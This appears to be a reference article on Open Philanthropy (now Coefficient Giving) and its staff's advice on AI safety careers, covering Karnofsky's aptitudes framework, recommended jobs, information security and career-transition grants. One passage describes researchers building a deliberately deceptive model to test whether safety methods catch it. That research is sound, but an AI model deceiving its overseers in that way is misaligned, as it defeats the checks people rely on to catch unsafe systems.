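# Open Philanthropy's views on which careers best reduce risk from advanced AI

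## Open Philanthropy and the choice between AI safety careers

Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and the largest philanthropic funder of work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its other causes include malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff have written a good deal in public about which AI safety jobs are worth taking, and it pays some people to retrain for them.

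Career advice from Open Philanthropy is hard to weigh. The staff who give it see more of the field than almost anyone, because they read funding applications and follow how grants turn out. But they also recruit from the people they advise, and some have since moved to AI companies or research groups.

### The organisation and its money

Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy would turn seven, ten or thirteen that year, depending on the starting point. The earliest starting point is 2011, when GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began a project called GiveWell Labs. The project grew into a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

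Good Ventures has remained the main source of money throughout. When the organisation changed its name on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through it and meant to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. The name change accompanied a plan to serve more donors, and the old programme areas became funds that others can pay into. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the total from all donors had reached $7 billion by September 2026, with $2 billion expected for that year alone.

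Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from one couple's fortune. If the staff who advise the couple come to think that one kind of job matters more than another, that money can go toward salaries for it, whereas an ordinary careers adviser can't fund the jobs they recommend.

### The options people compare

Three options come up often when people ask how to help. One is technical AI safety, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure their dangers. People in this field might test whether a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or work on interpretability, which tries to understand a model by studying its internal computations.

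AI governance is work on the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's call for governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, covered policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. It also covered technical governance, which applies engineering to policy problems, such as how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement about AI.

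Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. For example, a software engineer might stay at a bank and send a third of each month's salary to a safety research group.

The three categories overlap. Testing models for dangerous abilities is technical work, but much of its value comes from what officials and company boards do with the results. Many useful jobs also fit none of the three, such as running research groups, recruiting for them and deciding which of them to fund.

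Career capital is the stock of skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improves a person's later options. It is the usual reason for taking a job that does little for AI safety today, such as two years of ordinary machine learning engineering before a move into research. This reason is weaker the sooner one expects very powerful AI, because there is less time left to use that capital.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. For AI, Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists extreme misuse (such as designing biological weapons), loss of human control over AI agents, and changes too fast for institutions and armies to react sensibly.

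Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, gives one argument for working on risks from advanced AI: a bad enough catastrophe would cut off or spoil everything that comes after it. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about these risks, because a catastrophe in the next decade would harm people who are alive now. Both outlooks have been represented at Open Philanthropy. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky wrote that Alexander Berger led most of the work on verifiable impact within our lifetimes, while Karnofsky himself turned to causes aimed at the very long-run future.

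Much of the career discussion also took place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use reason and evidence to help others as much as possible. Berger told Smith that the label now "has a lot of baggage" but that the goal remains central to Coefficient Giving's work.

### Why a funder has views on careers

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would be transformative by 2036, changing the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This was a bold forecast at the time, and Open Philanthropy had very little idea what to do about it.

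Berger and Oehlsen illustrate the difficulty with a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the governance grants. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI in general would help, because economic growth can make politics calmer, or hurt, by leaving less time to prepare.

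A funder in that position has trouble funding specific outcomes, but it can fund people who might work out which outcomes to pursue. Open Philanthropy did roughly this. It supported academic research, set up institutions to study policy, and built what it calls talent pipelines, such as courses and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field. In the 2026 letter, Berger wrote that the early AI giving was short of both talent and "strategic clarity".

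Berger gives the example of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the programme, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026, MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

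That is an impressive record for a small grant, but the 80% figure comes from MATS itself. The programme admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, so a fair number of its alumni would probably have entered the field without it. Berger also discloses in a footnote that his wife had recently joined MATS as a research manager.

Paying for people stayed in the strategy after the field grew up. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen sorted the organisation's AI grants under three headings, which they called pillars:

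- **Visibility** is finding out what the most advanced AI systems can do, mainly by testing them, so that dangerous abilities do not take companies and governments by surprise.
- **Safeguards** are the technical methods and the policies that make the worst outcomes less likely, from training techniques and information security to safety standards and legislation.
- **Capacity** is the supply of able people and effective organisations that the other two depend on, and the money here goes to fellowships, graduate study, career advice and conferences.

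Funding the third pillar, capacity building, requires Open Philanthropy to have some view of which jobs need filling. In its call for capacity-building projects, it said one aim was to increase the number of careers devoted to the risks of advanced AI. It wanted people to enter technical alignment research, model evaluation, governance, information security and the economics of AI, and it offered to fund careers advisers such as 80,000 Hours.

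The pillars do not show which career to choose, however. Technical and policy people both appear under visibility and safeguards, with neither group ranked above the other. Earning to give is absent, as one would expect in a plan for spending money that the organisation already has.

### Whose views they are

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published an official ranking of careers. A ranking would fit poorly with the way they give. Berger and Oehlsen say that one of the organisation's principles is to support experts who disagree with it and with one another. They mention two papers, from groups Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether AI language models make a biological attack easier. One found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from the research institute RAND, found no substantial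 increase in the risk of an attack. In the 2026 letter, Berger says that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

Open Philanthropy staff have mostly written about this in personal posts, some with an explicit warning that the views are their own. The researcher Joe Carlsmith left for the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he discussed whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies, and made clear that he spoke for neither employer.

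The organisation speaks in its own name when it asks for applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call that was open in September 2026, seeks founders for ambitious AI safety projects. Such calls are good evidence of what the organisation will fund, but not of how it ranks different kinds of work, and a call can close for reasons other than a change in priorities. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, explains that the call for governance projects closed early that year because staff needed the time to find founders for missing projects, though they would have liked to keep the call open as well.

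Since so much of the record is personal, it matters who was speaking and what job they held.

Holden Karnofsky wrote the most about careers, including the 2021 essay on "aptitudes". He co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which he led as CEO and, from 2021, as co-CEO. In July 2023, after a leave of absence, he announced that he would become Director of AI Strategy and work only on AI (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). He left on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he left because his work no longer involved much grantmaking.

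Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, still listed him there in May 2026. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. These ties are relevant to his advice about jobs at AI companies.

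Karnofsky's posts are nonetheless the closest thing to an institutional position from the early years. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credited him with doing far more than anyone else to shape the organisation's culture and institutional views.

Alexander Berger has worked on the project since 2011. He became co-CEO in 2021 and sole CEO in July 2023, and he still held that post in September 2026. His background is in global health and American policy, and he admits in the 2026 letter that he at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. His later statements on the urgency of AI hiring therefore come from someone who changed his mind, and who as chief executive planned to hire about 70 people that year.

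Emily Oehlsen joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021 and became Managing Director in July 2023, in charge of global health and wellbeing. By March 2026 she was President and oversaw the work on global catastrophic risks. Her Coefficient Giving staff profile describes her as leading the work on AI and biosecurity.

Luke Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group in Berkeley. He started as a research analyst and later led its AI governance and policy grants. In July 2026 he handed American AI policy to a new colleague, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), and his title became Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy.

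**Claire Zabel** had the job most directly about careers of anyone on this list. She ran the capacity building team for global catastrophic risks from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. She now leads a team looking for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon.

Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016, led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and advised on AI strategy in 2025. She left that year and now studies loss-of-control risks at METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, according to METR's page *Ajeya Cotra*.

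**Julian Hazell** was the most junior of the seven. He joined the governance team as a program associate in August 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell* later listed him as a senior program associate who investigated grants on subjects from legal research to talent development. In 2026, after about two and a half years, he left for the Astralis Foundation, a smaller AI safety funder.

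## Karnofsky's 2021 aptitudes framework

Holden Karnofsky published his main piece on careers, *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 June 2021, while he was running Open Philanthropy. He offered it as a second opinion alongside the advice of 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches careers, and said he had spent much less time on the subject than its staff.

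Karnofsky's 2021 framework starts from what he called an aptitude, a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and later apply to several causes. 80,000 Hours tended at the time to start from a path, a planned route to a particular role on a particular problem. Other people start from a cause, such as AI or pandemics, and look for whatever job they can get in it.

Someone using Karnofsky's method first guesses which aptitude they could become very good at. They then take almost any job that exercises it, inside or outside effective altruism, and watch for signs that they are on track, mostly ordinary ones such as promotions and the opinion of colleagues. They guess again if the signs are poor; otherwise they carry on and later take the skill to whichever cause needs it. Karnofsky was blunter about that last step in an August 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky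 on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, where he tells people to work on AI once they are very good at their work and no longer growing quickly.

His main argument for the method is that it gives people better feedback. Whether a job comes up on a chosen path is partly luck, so people learn little about what to do next from failing to get one. When the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, asked why fit for an aptitude should be easier to judge, Karnofsky replied, "I'm not really sure why I think that, to be honest." His example is still persuasive. A project manager who keeps getting raises will probably continue to improve, whereas a good first year in a twenty-year plan is weak evidence of how year fifteen will go.

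Karnofsky seems to have applied this even when it went against his own interests. He told people weighing a job at Open Philanthropy to ignore its impact and go wherever they would learn most, including to a tech company.

### The nine aptitudes

Karnofsky chose aptitudes that he thought had relatively high potential for longtermist goals, and said he had surely missed some.

- Organisation building, running and boosting covers management, recruiting, finance, law and other skills that almost any organisation needs.
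- Political and bureaucratic aptitudes are those of someone who rises to an influential post in a government or a body such as the World Bank.
- Conceptual and empirical research means working out answers to questions such as when transformative AI will arrive, or how to divide money among grantees.
- Communicators explain existing ideas to a particular audience, as journalists and podcasters do.
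- Entrepreneurs found an organisation and build it up until it can run without them.
- Community building means bringing together people with common goals. A good sign, after one to three years, is a group with ten or more regulars, a handful of them highly promising.
- Software engineering is useful at AI companies and in any organisation that does heavy data analysis.
- Information security is the work of protecting data from theft and tampering.
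- Academia means a PhD, publications and eventually, with luck, a professorship.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the last two are also paths. He said on the podcast that his framework adds nothing to the advice that someone who wants to be an economics professor should get an economics PhD.

Neither technical AI safety nor AI governance has its own heading in the essay. Karnofsky discusses technical safety under software engineering, because engineers at companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind worked directly on alignment research. It also fits under academia, where he notes that early success in AI research can lead to a scientist's job at a private lab. He mentions governance as the kind of topic a new researcher doesn't need to settle on in advance. He doesn't say how to choose between technical work and governance.

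### How the tests work for research and government

Karnofsky thought research was one of the hardest of the nine aptitudes to succeed at, because it takes so much self-direction. He suggested a way to try it without an employer, which is to pick a question, study it until you have a view based on your own reasoning, write that view up in public and argue about it with whoever responds. The question could be the odds of a nuclear winter this century, or whether one chapter of a well-known book holds up. He didn't think the work had to be original, since people often find the gaps in a standard argument only when they try to write it down.

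He gave four milestones: the person is actually producing writing, which he expected to be the hardest milestone for many; they believe they have made several points that are new, valid and of some importance; at least several people whose judgement they respect agree; and they are meeting people who could lead them to funding or a job.

Karnofsky's "very rough impression/guess" was that someone who was an excellent fit would mostly reach these milestones in a year of full-time effort, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time schedule adds up to only five to seven months of full-time work, which he explains by saying that ideas keep developing in the background between sessions. It also lets someone with an ordinary job try the test. The time counts from when a person sets time aside and intends to try, so it includes months in which they fail to write anything.

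To test an aptitude for government work, Karnofsky suggested first identifying an institution where one could be happy and productive for a long time while playing by its rules, then asking senior people there how long it takes to advance and what the work is like day to day. After that, almost any job would do, whether or not it related to AI. The measure is how fast the person advances by the institution's own standards, and he thought colleagues could usually give a fair assessment after about a year. He was wary of starting with graduate school, where someone can spend years without learning much about the career itself. Because advancement depends largely on staying, he also wanted people to ask whether they could sustain the work.

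The government test is easier to judge independently, because a civil servant's colleagues can assess their work without sharing any of their views about AI, while the researcher has to rely partly on their own opinion of their points. But promotion mainly shows an ability to get promoted. Wiblin raised a related worry, that experts in AI or international relations have knowledge and contacts that newcomers can't easily match. Karnofsky agreed that an AI policy adviser would need AI expertise at some point, but he thought it could come later. Many of the best AI scientists he knew had started in biology or physics and caught up "frighteningly quickly".

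### Does fit matter more than the choice of aptitude?

Karnofsky's main opinion about which aptitude does the most good was that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". On this view, an outstanding communicator does far more good than a researcher who is barely keeping their job, even if research is the more important field in theory. He turned this into a rule of thumb, "Minimize N", where N is the number of people more in demand for an aptitude than you are.

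To illustrate the claim with invented numbers, suppose the best performers achieve 100 times as much as the weakest, and the same level of performance is worth 3 times as much in research as in communication. On a scale from 1 to 100, a student would be a 5 at research and a 40 at communication. Research would be worth 5 × 3 = 15 and communication 40 × 1 = 40, so communication would be the better choice.

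With the figures reversed, performance ranges only from 1 to 3, but research is worth 100 times as much as communication. The worst possible researcher then scores 1 × 100 = 100, and the best possible communicator scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the student should do research almost regardless of fit.

Karnofsky gave no data for either figure. On the podcast he said that justified empirical beliefs about career choice are hard to get, and that he mostly looks at people doing great things and asks how they got there. This method leaves out everyone who took the same path and did not succeed.

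On the first figure, 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders across several fields in which the most productive contributor was about 100 times as prolific as the least. But 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), which summarises a review by Benjamin Todd and Max Daniel, reports that the gaps vary enormously by type of work. In a sample of startups, around 1% of founders held 80% of the equity, while in many regular jobs the top tenth of workers produced only about a quarter of the output. Karnofsky's claim is therefore more plausible for entrepreneurs and researchers than for office managers, whom he lists under organisation building.

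A large spread also matters only if people can predict where they will fall in it. Lottery winnings vary hugely, for example, but nobody can predict their own. If the student in the example can't judge their own talents well, their best guesses might be 20 for research and 30 for communication. Research then scores higher, by 60 to 30, even though the true spread is 100-fold. Even the best hiring tests correlate only about 0.4 with job performance, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Todd and Daniel nonetheless guessed that fit predicts sizeable differences in some fields. They found the clearest evidence in science, where scores in school mathematics olympiads predict later publications.

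On the podcast, Karnofsky asked whether the "predictable variance" between causes or paths is larger than the variance in how good a person will be at the work. He considered predictability only for causes and paths, but fit has to be predictable too. His best defence is that his method has people try the work first, and a year in a job should be more informative than a hiring test. That makes the claim strongest for someone who has tried two aptitudes and weakest for a student who has tried none, though students are the people he most wanted to help.

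The claim also covers only the nine aptitudes Karnofsky had already picked for their potential, and it is plausible when limited this way. He told Wiblin that for almost any two on the list, he would rather have a good person at one than an okay person at the other, and that he was not telling people to do whatever they happen to be good at. He accepted that some aptitudes probably do more good than others, but said any ranking from him would be "pretty wild guesses".

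The framework's headings are so broad that it gives limited guidance on choosing a job. Software engineering, for example, includes both alignment research and building an online shop's checkout page. Which of those jobs someone takes could matter a great deal, even if their choice of aptitude doesn't.

Taken literally, "Minimize N" favours obscure skills, because it is easy to rank near the top when hardly anyone else is competing. Karnofsky's looser wording, "Do what you'll succeed at", avoids this problem.

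Karnofsky's other rule was to take intuitions and feelings seriously. He wanted them to guide what a person tries next, because people learn faster when they are curious, but he didn't think they showed which final job was right. His advice therefore conflicts less than it seems to with that of 80,000 Hours, which warns against going with one's gut, a poor guide to decisions whose results take years to arrive.

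### Helping from any job

Many people will build a skill and still never get a job working on the causes they care about most. Karnofsky described an "aptitude-agnostic" vision of how these people can help. They can introduce friends and colleagues to longtermist ideas, improve community events by attending and complaining about what doesn't work, be people others respect, and raise children. On the podcast he added that successful people get to know other successful people, whom they can influence.

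Karnofsky particularly emphasized being ready to switch careers. Someone thriving in an unrelated career may one day get a chance to do important work at much lower pay and status, and taking it requires savings and the right state of mind. He thought a person who excelled at their job and was truly prepared to leave it would often have a higher expected impact than someone doing mediocre work in a supposedly top-priority role. He may be right, but few people can know whether they would accept the pay cut until they are offered such a job.

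Karnofsky deliberately put donating late in the list because he thought people had probably overemphasised earning to give. Longtermists had no obvious place to send unlimited sums, so he suggested investing the money or entering a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a random winner decides where the whole pot goes. In the interview he said earning to give wasn't worthless but "looks a lot worse than it used to", because longtermists had plenty of money relative to the number of people who could use it well or judge where it should go. He still saw a benefit in more donors, since the prospect of Open Philanthropy supplying more than half of all longtermist money had been unhealthy and had strained his dealings with people in the community.

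Karnofsky closed the essay by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they imagine a particular person would want. An adviser knows too little about other people's lives. The warning was sensible because Karnofsky headed a large funder, and people who hoped for a grant had good reason to guess at his preferences.

### Objections and replies

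In a comment on the essay, Linch doubted that conventional success was a good sign. Linch's impression was that, among longtermists they knew, over 60% of those with PhDs from top universities regretted finishing them, and over 80% of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. Karnofsky replied that he was sceptical of advanced degrees by default and had meant only that doing well by a field's usual standards is an early sign of fit for many of the aptitudes.

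Linch also questioned spending ten or twenty years mastering one skill. In new fields, people often succeed through short, very intense effort, as some early cryptocurrency traders and amateur pandemic forecasters did, and Linch's impression was that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important AI safety work. If the critical period for AI ("crunch time") is similar, it may be better to practise dropping everything for an urgent problem instead. Karnofsky called this a good point about new fields, but he thought that dropping everything takes readiness more than practice. He also expected that in a crisis many of the best opportunities would go to people who were already senior in AI companies or government, could run large projects, or had spent years working with large models.

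Each could be right about different people. But Linch's argument has grown stronger with time, because someone who started a ten-year career path in June 2021 would be only a little over halfway through it in December 2026.

Another reader wrote, six months after reading the essay, that it had probably harmed them by giving them "the idea that I could sorta continue life as normal" while building general skills. They thought ambitious people should first work out what needs to happen in the world and then acquire the skills for it, and they were suspicious of any advice that left people doing what they had already planned. Karnofsky's comments on the podcast partly answer this. He said that someone with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job, and he agreed with Wiblin that people who can already get the job they ultimately want should generally take it. But he also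 said, as a point in the framework's favour, that in career conversations he had often "just given people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway", which is what this reader objected to.

A third commenter pointed out that the entrepreneur section covered longtermist organisations but not getting rich, even though Open Philanthropy exists because some founders became wealthy and gave the money away. Karnofsky replied that he had mentioned ordinary startups as a way to learn, but conceded that he should have been clearer that they can also make money and have an impact in other ways. He added a note on philanthropy to the essay.

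80,000 Hours mostly agreed with Karnofsky. Its staff replied that he perhaps put more weight on personal fit than they did, and that their own five career categories were too high-level. Wiblin found so much agreement "slightly suspicious", and listeners could reasonably have agreed, since he had told them that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Karnofsky thought career advice was too general a subject for sharp disagreement.

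Wiblin objected that a person who could be good at something important, but exceptional at nothing, might follow the advice into an unimportant field and get "the worst of both worlds". Karnofsky replied that his argument "scales down okay", because being good still beats being okay, but added that he hadn't built a model.

The remaining difference was the order of the steps. In 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, from September 2021, Todd multiplied an option's average impact by a person's fit for it, much as in the invented example above, but advised people to find some high-impact paths first and then choose among them by fit. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, written for a Stanford conference in April 2022, drew on Karnofsky's essay but still had students begin with the problems that need solving.

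80,000 Hours later moved closer to Karnofsky's approach. Hilton (2024) wrote in *80,000 Hours' new series on building skills* that Karnofsky's post had partly inspired the charity's decision to focus on skills. At least five of the charity's eight skill sets closely match the aptitudes Karnofsky described. In 2023 and 2024, Karnofsky became more specific and published lists of particular AI jobs.

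## The AI jobs staff recommended and the grants for entering them

Karnofsky published the first of these lists on his personal blog, Cold Takes, on 10 February 2023, while he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy. His earlier advice started from people's aptitudes, but *Jobs that can help with the most important century* starts from four things he thought would reduce the danger: research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), enforced safety standards, AI companies that are both careful and successful, and security strong enough to prevent theft.

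| Role | Why he thought it would help | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | Makes powerful systems safer and shows how dangerous they are | People with technical ability, not necessarily in AI |
| Information security | Stops thieves from copying a powerful model and using it carelessly | Security experts, or people willing to start in a junior job outside AI |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Helps a careful company succeed | Generalists, with major pros and cons |
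| Government and think tanks | Gives officials good advice about AI | Generalists who can wait a long time for results |
| Politics | Helps sane and reasonable people win power | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | Gives better warning of what is coming | People with a strong forecasting record, even part-time |
| "Meta" careers | Helps other people learn about the issues and find useful jobs | Mostly generalists |
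| Low-guidance projects | Fills gaps, such as writing safety standards or training company board members | The few people who read the description and think "That's me" |

He expected the list to change a lot from year to year, and he did not rank technical work against governance. The low-guidance projects came last only because few people would fit them. He thought a success there could have huge benefits.

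Within research, Karnofsky thought two subjects were even more neglected than alignment. One was threat assessment, or finding out how dangerous AI systems might become. Medical researchers give mice cancer to test treatments, and AI researchers could similarly build a deliberately deceptive model to see whether existing safety methods catch it. The other was making models hard to misuse, for example to build biological weapons. In government, he especially valued people who understand the state of AI in countries that are hard to understand from outside, since officials deciding whether to hurry or hold back need to know what those countries are doing.

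He also advised people who could find only a mediocre fit to stay out of AI for the time being and build skills, and people who found a good fit to work about as hard as they would at any other job. He had seen people go "all in", and thought it was bad for their judgement as well as their mental health.

### Information security

In the post, Karnofsky compared security with alignment by how much one more good person would help. "It's plausible to me that security is as important as alignment right now," he wrote. This doesn't imply that the two problems are equally large.

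He reasoned that a trained AI model is software, which makes it far harder to guard than uranium, and that it may become valuable enough for a government to make an all-out effort to steal it. A careful company's safety work does much less good if a careless group is running a stolen copy of its model. AI companies were already struggling to hire good security people. Newcomers could learn the trade from the large security profession outside AI, which made security an easier path than alignment.

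Karnofsky noted that it sounds odd for a field with plenty of mentors to be badly short of people. He answered that most good security people weren't working on AI. He expected them to move into AI eventually if it became extraordinarily capable, but by then it might be too late for work that takes years.

The shortage is a good reason to think an extra person would be useful, but it is less clear that one person would make much difference against the most serious thieves. If a company needs fifty more specialists to keep out a foreign intelligence service, the first one it hires may not change the outcome, although they could still stop a less capable attacker. Karnofsky didn't estimate how many people it would take, and his argument doesn't support a word much stronger than "plausible".

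### Non-safety jobs at AI companies

Karnofsky was more torn about jobs at AI companies that have nothing to do with safety or security, such as sales or accounting. Some people think these jobs do more harm than good because they help companies build dangerous AI before the world is ready. He called this view "a pretty reasonable take".

The case in favour is that helping "Company X" succeed might be worth speeding up AI development somewhat, if the company would handle powerful AI more carefully than its rivals. An accountant who helps Company X grow has probably done some good if it takes customers from a less careful rival, but may have done harm if the rival responds by hurrying its next model. An outsider can't easily tell which will happen. Karnofsky also admitted that it would be very hard for a company to stay among the leaders while prioritising safety.

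He said employees can also influence a company by speaking up, though he generally advised against taking a job mainly for that reason. Another benefit he mentioned is that they learn about AI, which may help them move to something better.

Karnofsky had a personal stake in this question. He disclosed in a footnote that his wife, Anthropic's president, held shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He also sat on the boards of Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that he named as possible employers and that Open Philanthropy funded. These ties are a reason to discount his case for Company X somewhat, though he stated the opposing view first.

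### Advice to donors

In 2023, Karnofsky wrote that "right now there aren't a lot of obvious places to donate." He mentioned the Long-Term Future Fund, but Open Philanthropy had supported the fund and an Open Philanthropy employee chaired it, so donors wouldn't have got a fully independent second opinion on where money should go.

As in 2021, he also suggested setting money aside, this time perhaps in investments likely to grow if AI became much more capable. The donor would then have the most to give when it was most needed. He expected better opportunities to appear as it became clearer which actions would help, and safety research to become more expensive because it would require access to ever larger models.

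### Named employers in 2024

Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy, published *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* on 18 January 2024. He named the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that needed engineers and cybersecurity staff, and three fellowships that place people in American policy jobs, run by AAAS, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress. He also named METR, which had fewer openings, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

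He recommended only two kinds of jobs at the AI companies, alignment research and work on their policies for managing dangerous models, so his doubts about non-safety jobs don't apply to this list.

Many of the jobs were part of one plan. Researchers would build tests of what AI systems can do, such as whether a model can explain in detail how to make a biological weapon. Companies or regulators would make the tests routine, and a developer whose model got a worrying result would have to add protections or stop. Eventually an international body would enforce the rules. In February 2023 Karnofsky had classed much of this work as low-guidance projects, but within a year newcomers could join established teams.

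Karnofsky chose the employers by looking for organisations focused on AI with at least ten open roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. He added METR, which he advised, and one other organisation that fell short of the threshold. The resulting list roughly matched the one he would have written from memory. The rule makes sense for newcomers, who are better off where there are many vacancies and clear goals. But it doesn't measure how much good a job does, and it leaves out a small group with one vital opening.

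Karnofsky again disclosed his marriage and the resulting financial interest, which meant his household would gain if two of the three listed companies succeeded. He listed the three by number of employees, which put Anthropic last, and said he had no part in hiring at any of the organisations. The ten-role rule also gave him less room to favour anyone.

In July 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy and joining Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours an interview, which appeared in October as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He described many well-defined jobs and advised people to choose among the promising ones by personal fit. He also thought the case for donating was getting stronger, partly because it was awkward for a few very large funders to cover everything. He acknowledged that he was "not exactly a neutral party" on the merits of Anthropic.

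### Grants for changing careers

Open Philanthropy also paid people to prepare for jobs like these, through a programme it launched in 2020. According to the announcement *Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, the money was mainly for graduate study, and applicants had to be early in their careers. People interested in biosecurity had a separate scholarship.

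In 2023 Open Philanthropy opened the programme to people at any career stage, merged the biosecurity scholarship into it and renamed it career development and transition funding. The new terms also made clear that the programme would pay for more than degrees, a rule staff already followed.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists activities that applicants can seek funding for, including graduate school, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates, postdocs and periods of career exploration. For example, a software engineer could request funding for three months to earn security certificates, or a professor for a year's sabbatical to explore technical safety or governance.

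The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, an academic transcript if the applicant has one, and a few further questions. People in any country can apply at any time. Staff sometimes hold a brief video interview, and they aim to decide within six weeks. There is no quota, so in principle everyone who meets the standard gets a grant.

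Coefficient Giving judges applications on three main points:

- The plan has to be credible. Applicants explain how the activity leads to a career and how that career would reduce a global catastrophic risk. A plan can be unlikely to work out, provided the applicant has thought about it critically and in some detail.
- Applicants need the ability to make a substantial contribution, and the programme prefers people who have already thought hard about these risks.
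- The grant has to make a difference. Staff may turn down a promising person who has equivalent support from elsewhere.

A doctoral student with a stipend can still meet the third test if the stipend comes with heavy teaching duties or limits what they can research. Recipients have to report any other income during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then reduce the amount or shorten the period.

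In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes its own grants to people changing careers. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. The programme's page lists no later change, and applications remain open.

BlueDot Impact's grants differ somewhat from Coefficient Giving's. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and require full-time work and weekly progress updates. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. It generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD because it thinks that, for most people, a degree isn't the most direct route into the field. Coefficient Giving's own examples include a master's, a PhD and law school. BlueDot also can't send money to some countries, including India and China. Someone who wants a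 degree would probably do better to start with Coefficient Giving, while someone who already has work to show and wants to begin immediately might do better with BlueDot, which decides in about two weeks.

### The governance skills Open Philanthropy wanted

Shortly after the 2023 widening, *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described twelve kinds of people Hazell hoped would apply. He was then a junior member of the governance team, and he based the list partly on conversations with many experts about gaps in the field.

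Several of the twelve would not normally think of themselves as working in governance. Hazell wanted hardware engineers from firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to work on reducing risk through the chips AI runs on. He also wanted machine learning researchers to test models, security specialists to protect them from theft, and a biologist with experience in biosecurity policy to study how AI might be misused in biotechnology.

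Hazell's other, more predictable profiles included a Washington policy professional with a record of changing policy, ideally with both parties, and lawyers who knew technology, antitrust or liability law. Hazell also wanted a national security expert with treaty experience, someone who had written technical standards, a growth economist, an academic who could found a research institute, and a good writer suited to journalism. One profile was simply someone with ten or more years of professional experience, excellent management and people skills, and an interest in policy.

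Nearly all of these people are well into a career, and none is a student. That fits Karnofsky's 2021 advice to become very good at something first and apply it to AI later. It also makes the old early-career limit look like a mistake for governance. But Hazell said there were many promising profiles he hadn't covered, so the list doesn't rule students out.

### How much the programme spent

Open Philanthropy recorded about $1.77 million for the February 2021 round, in *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, and about $4.83 million for February 2022, each spread over two years.

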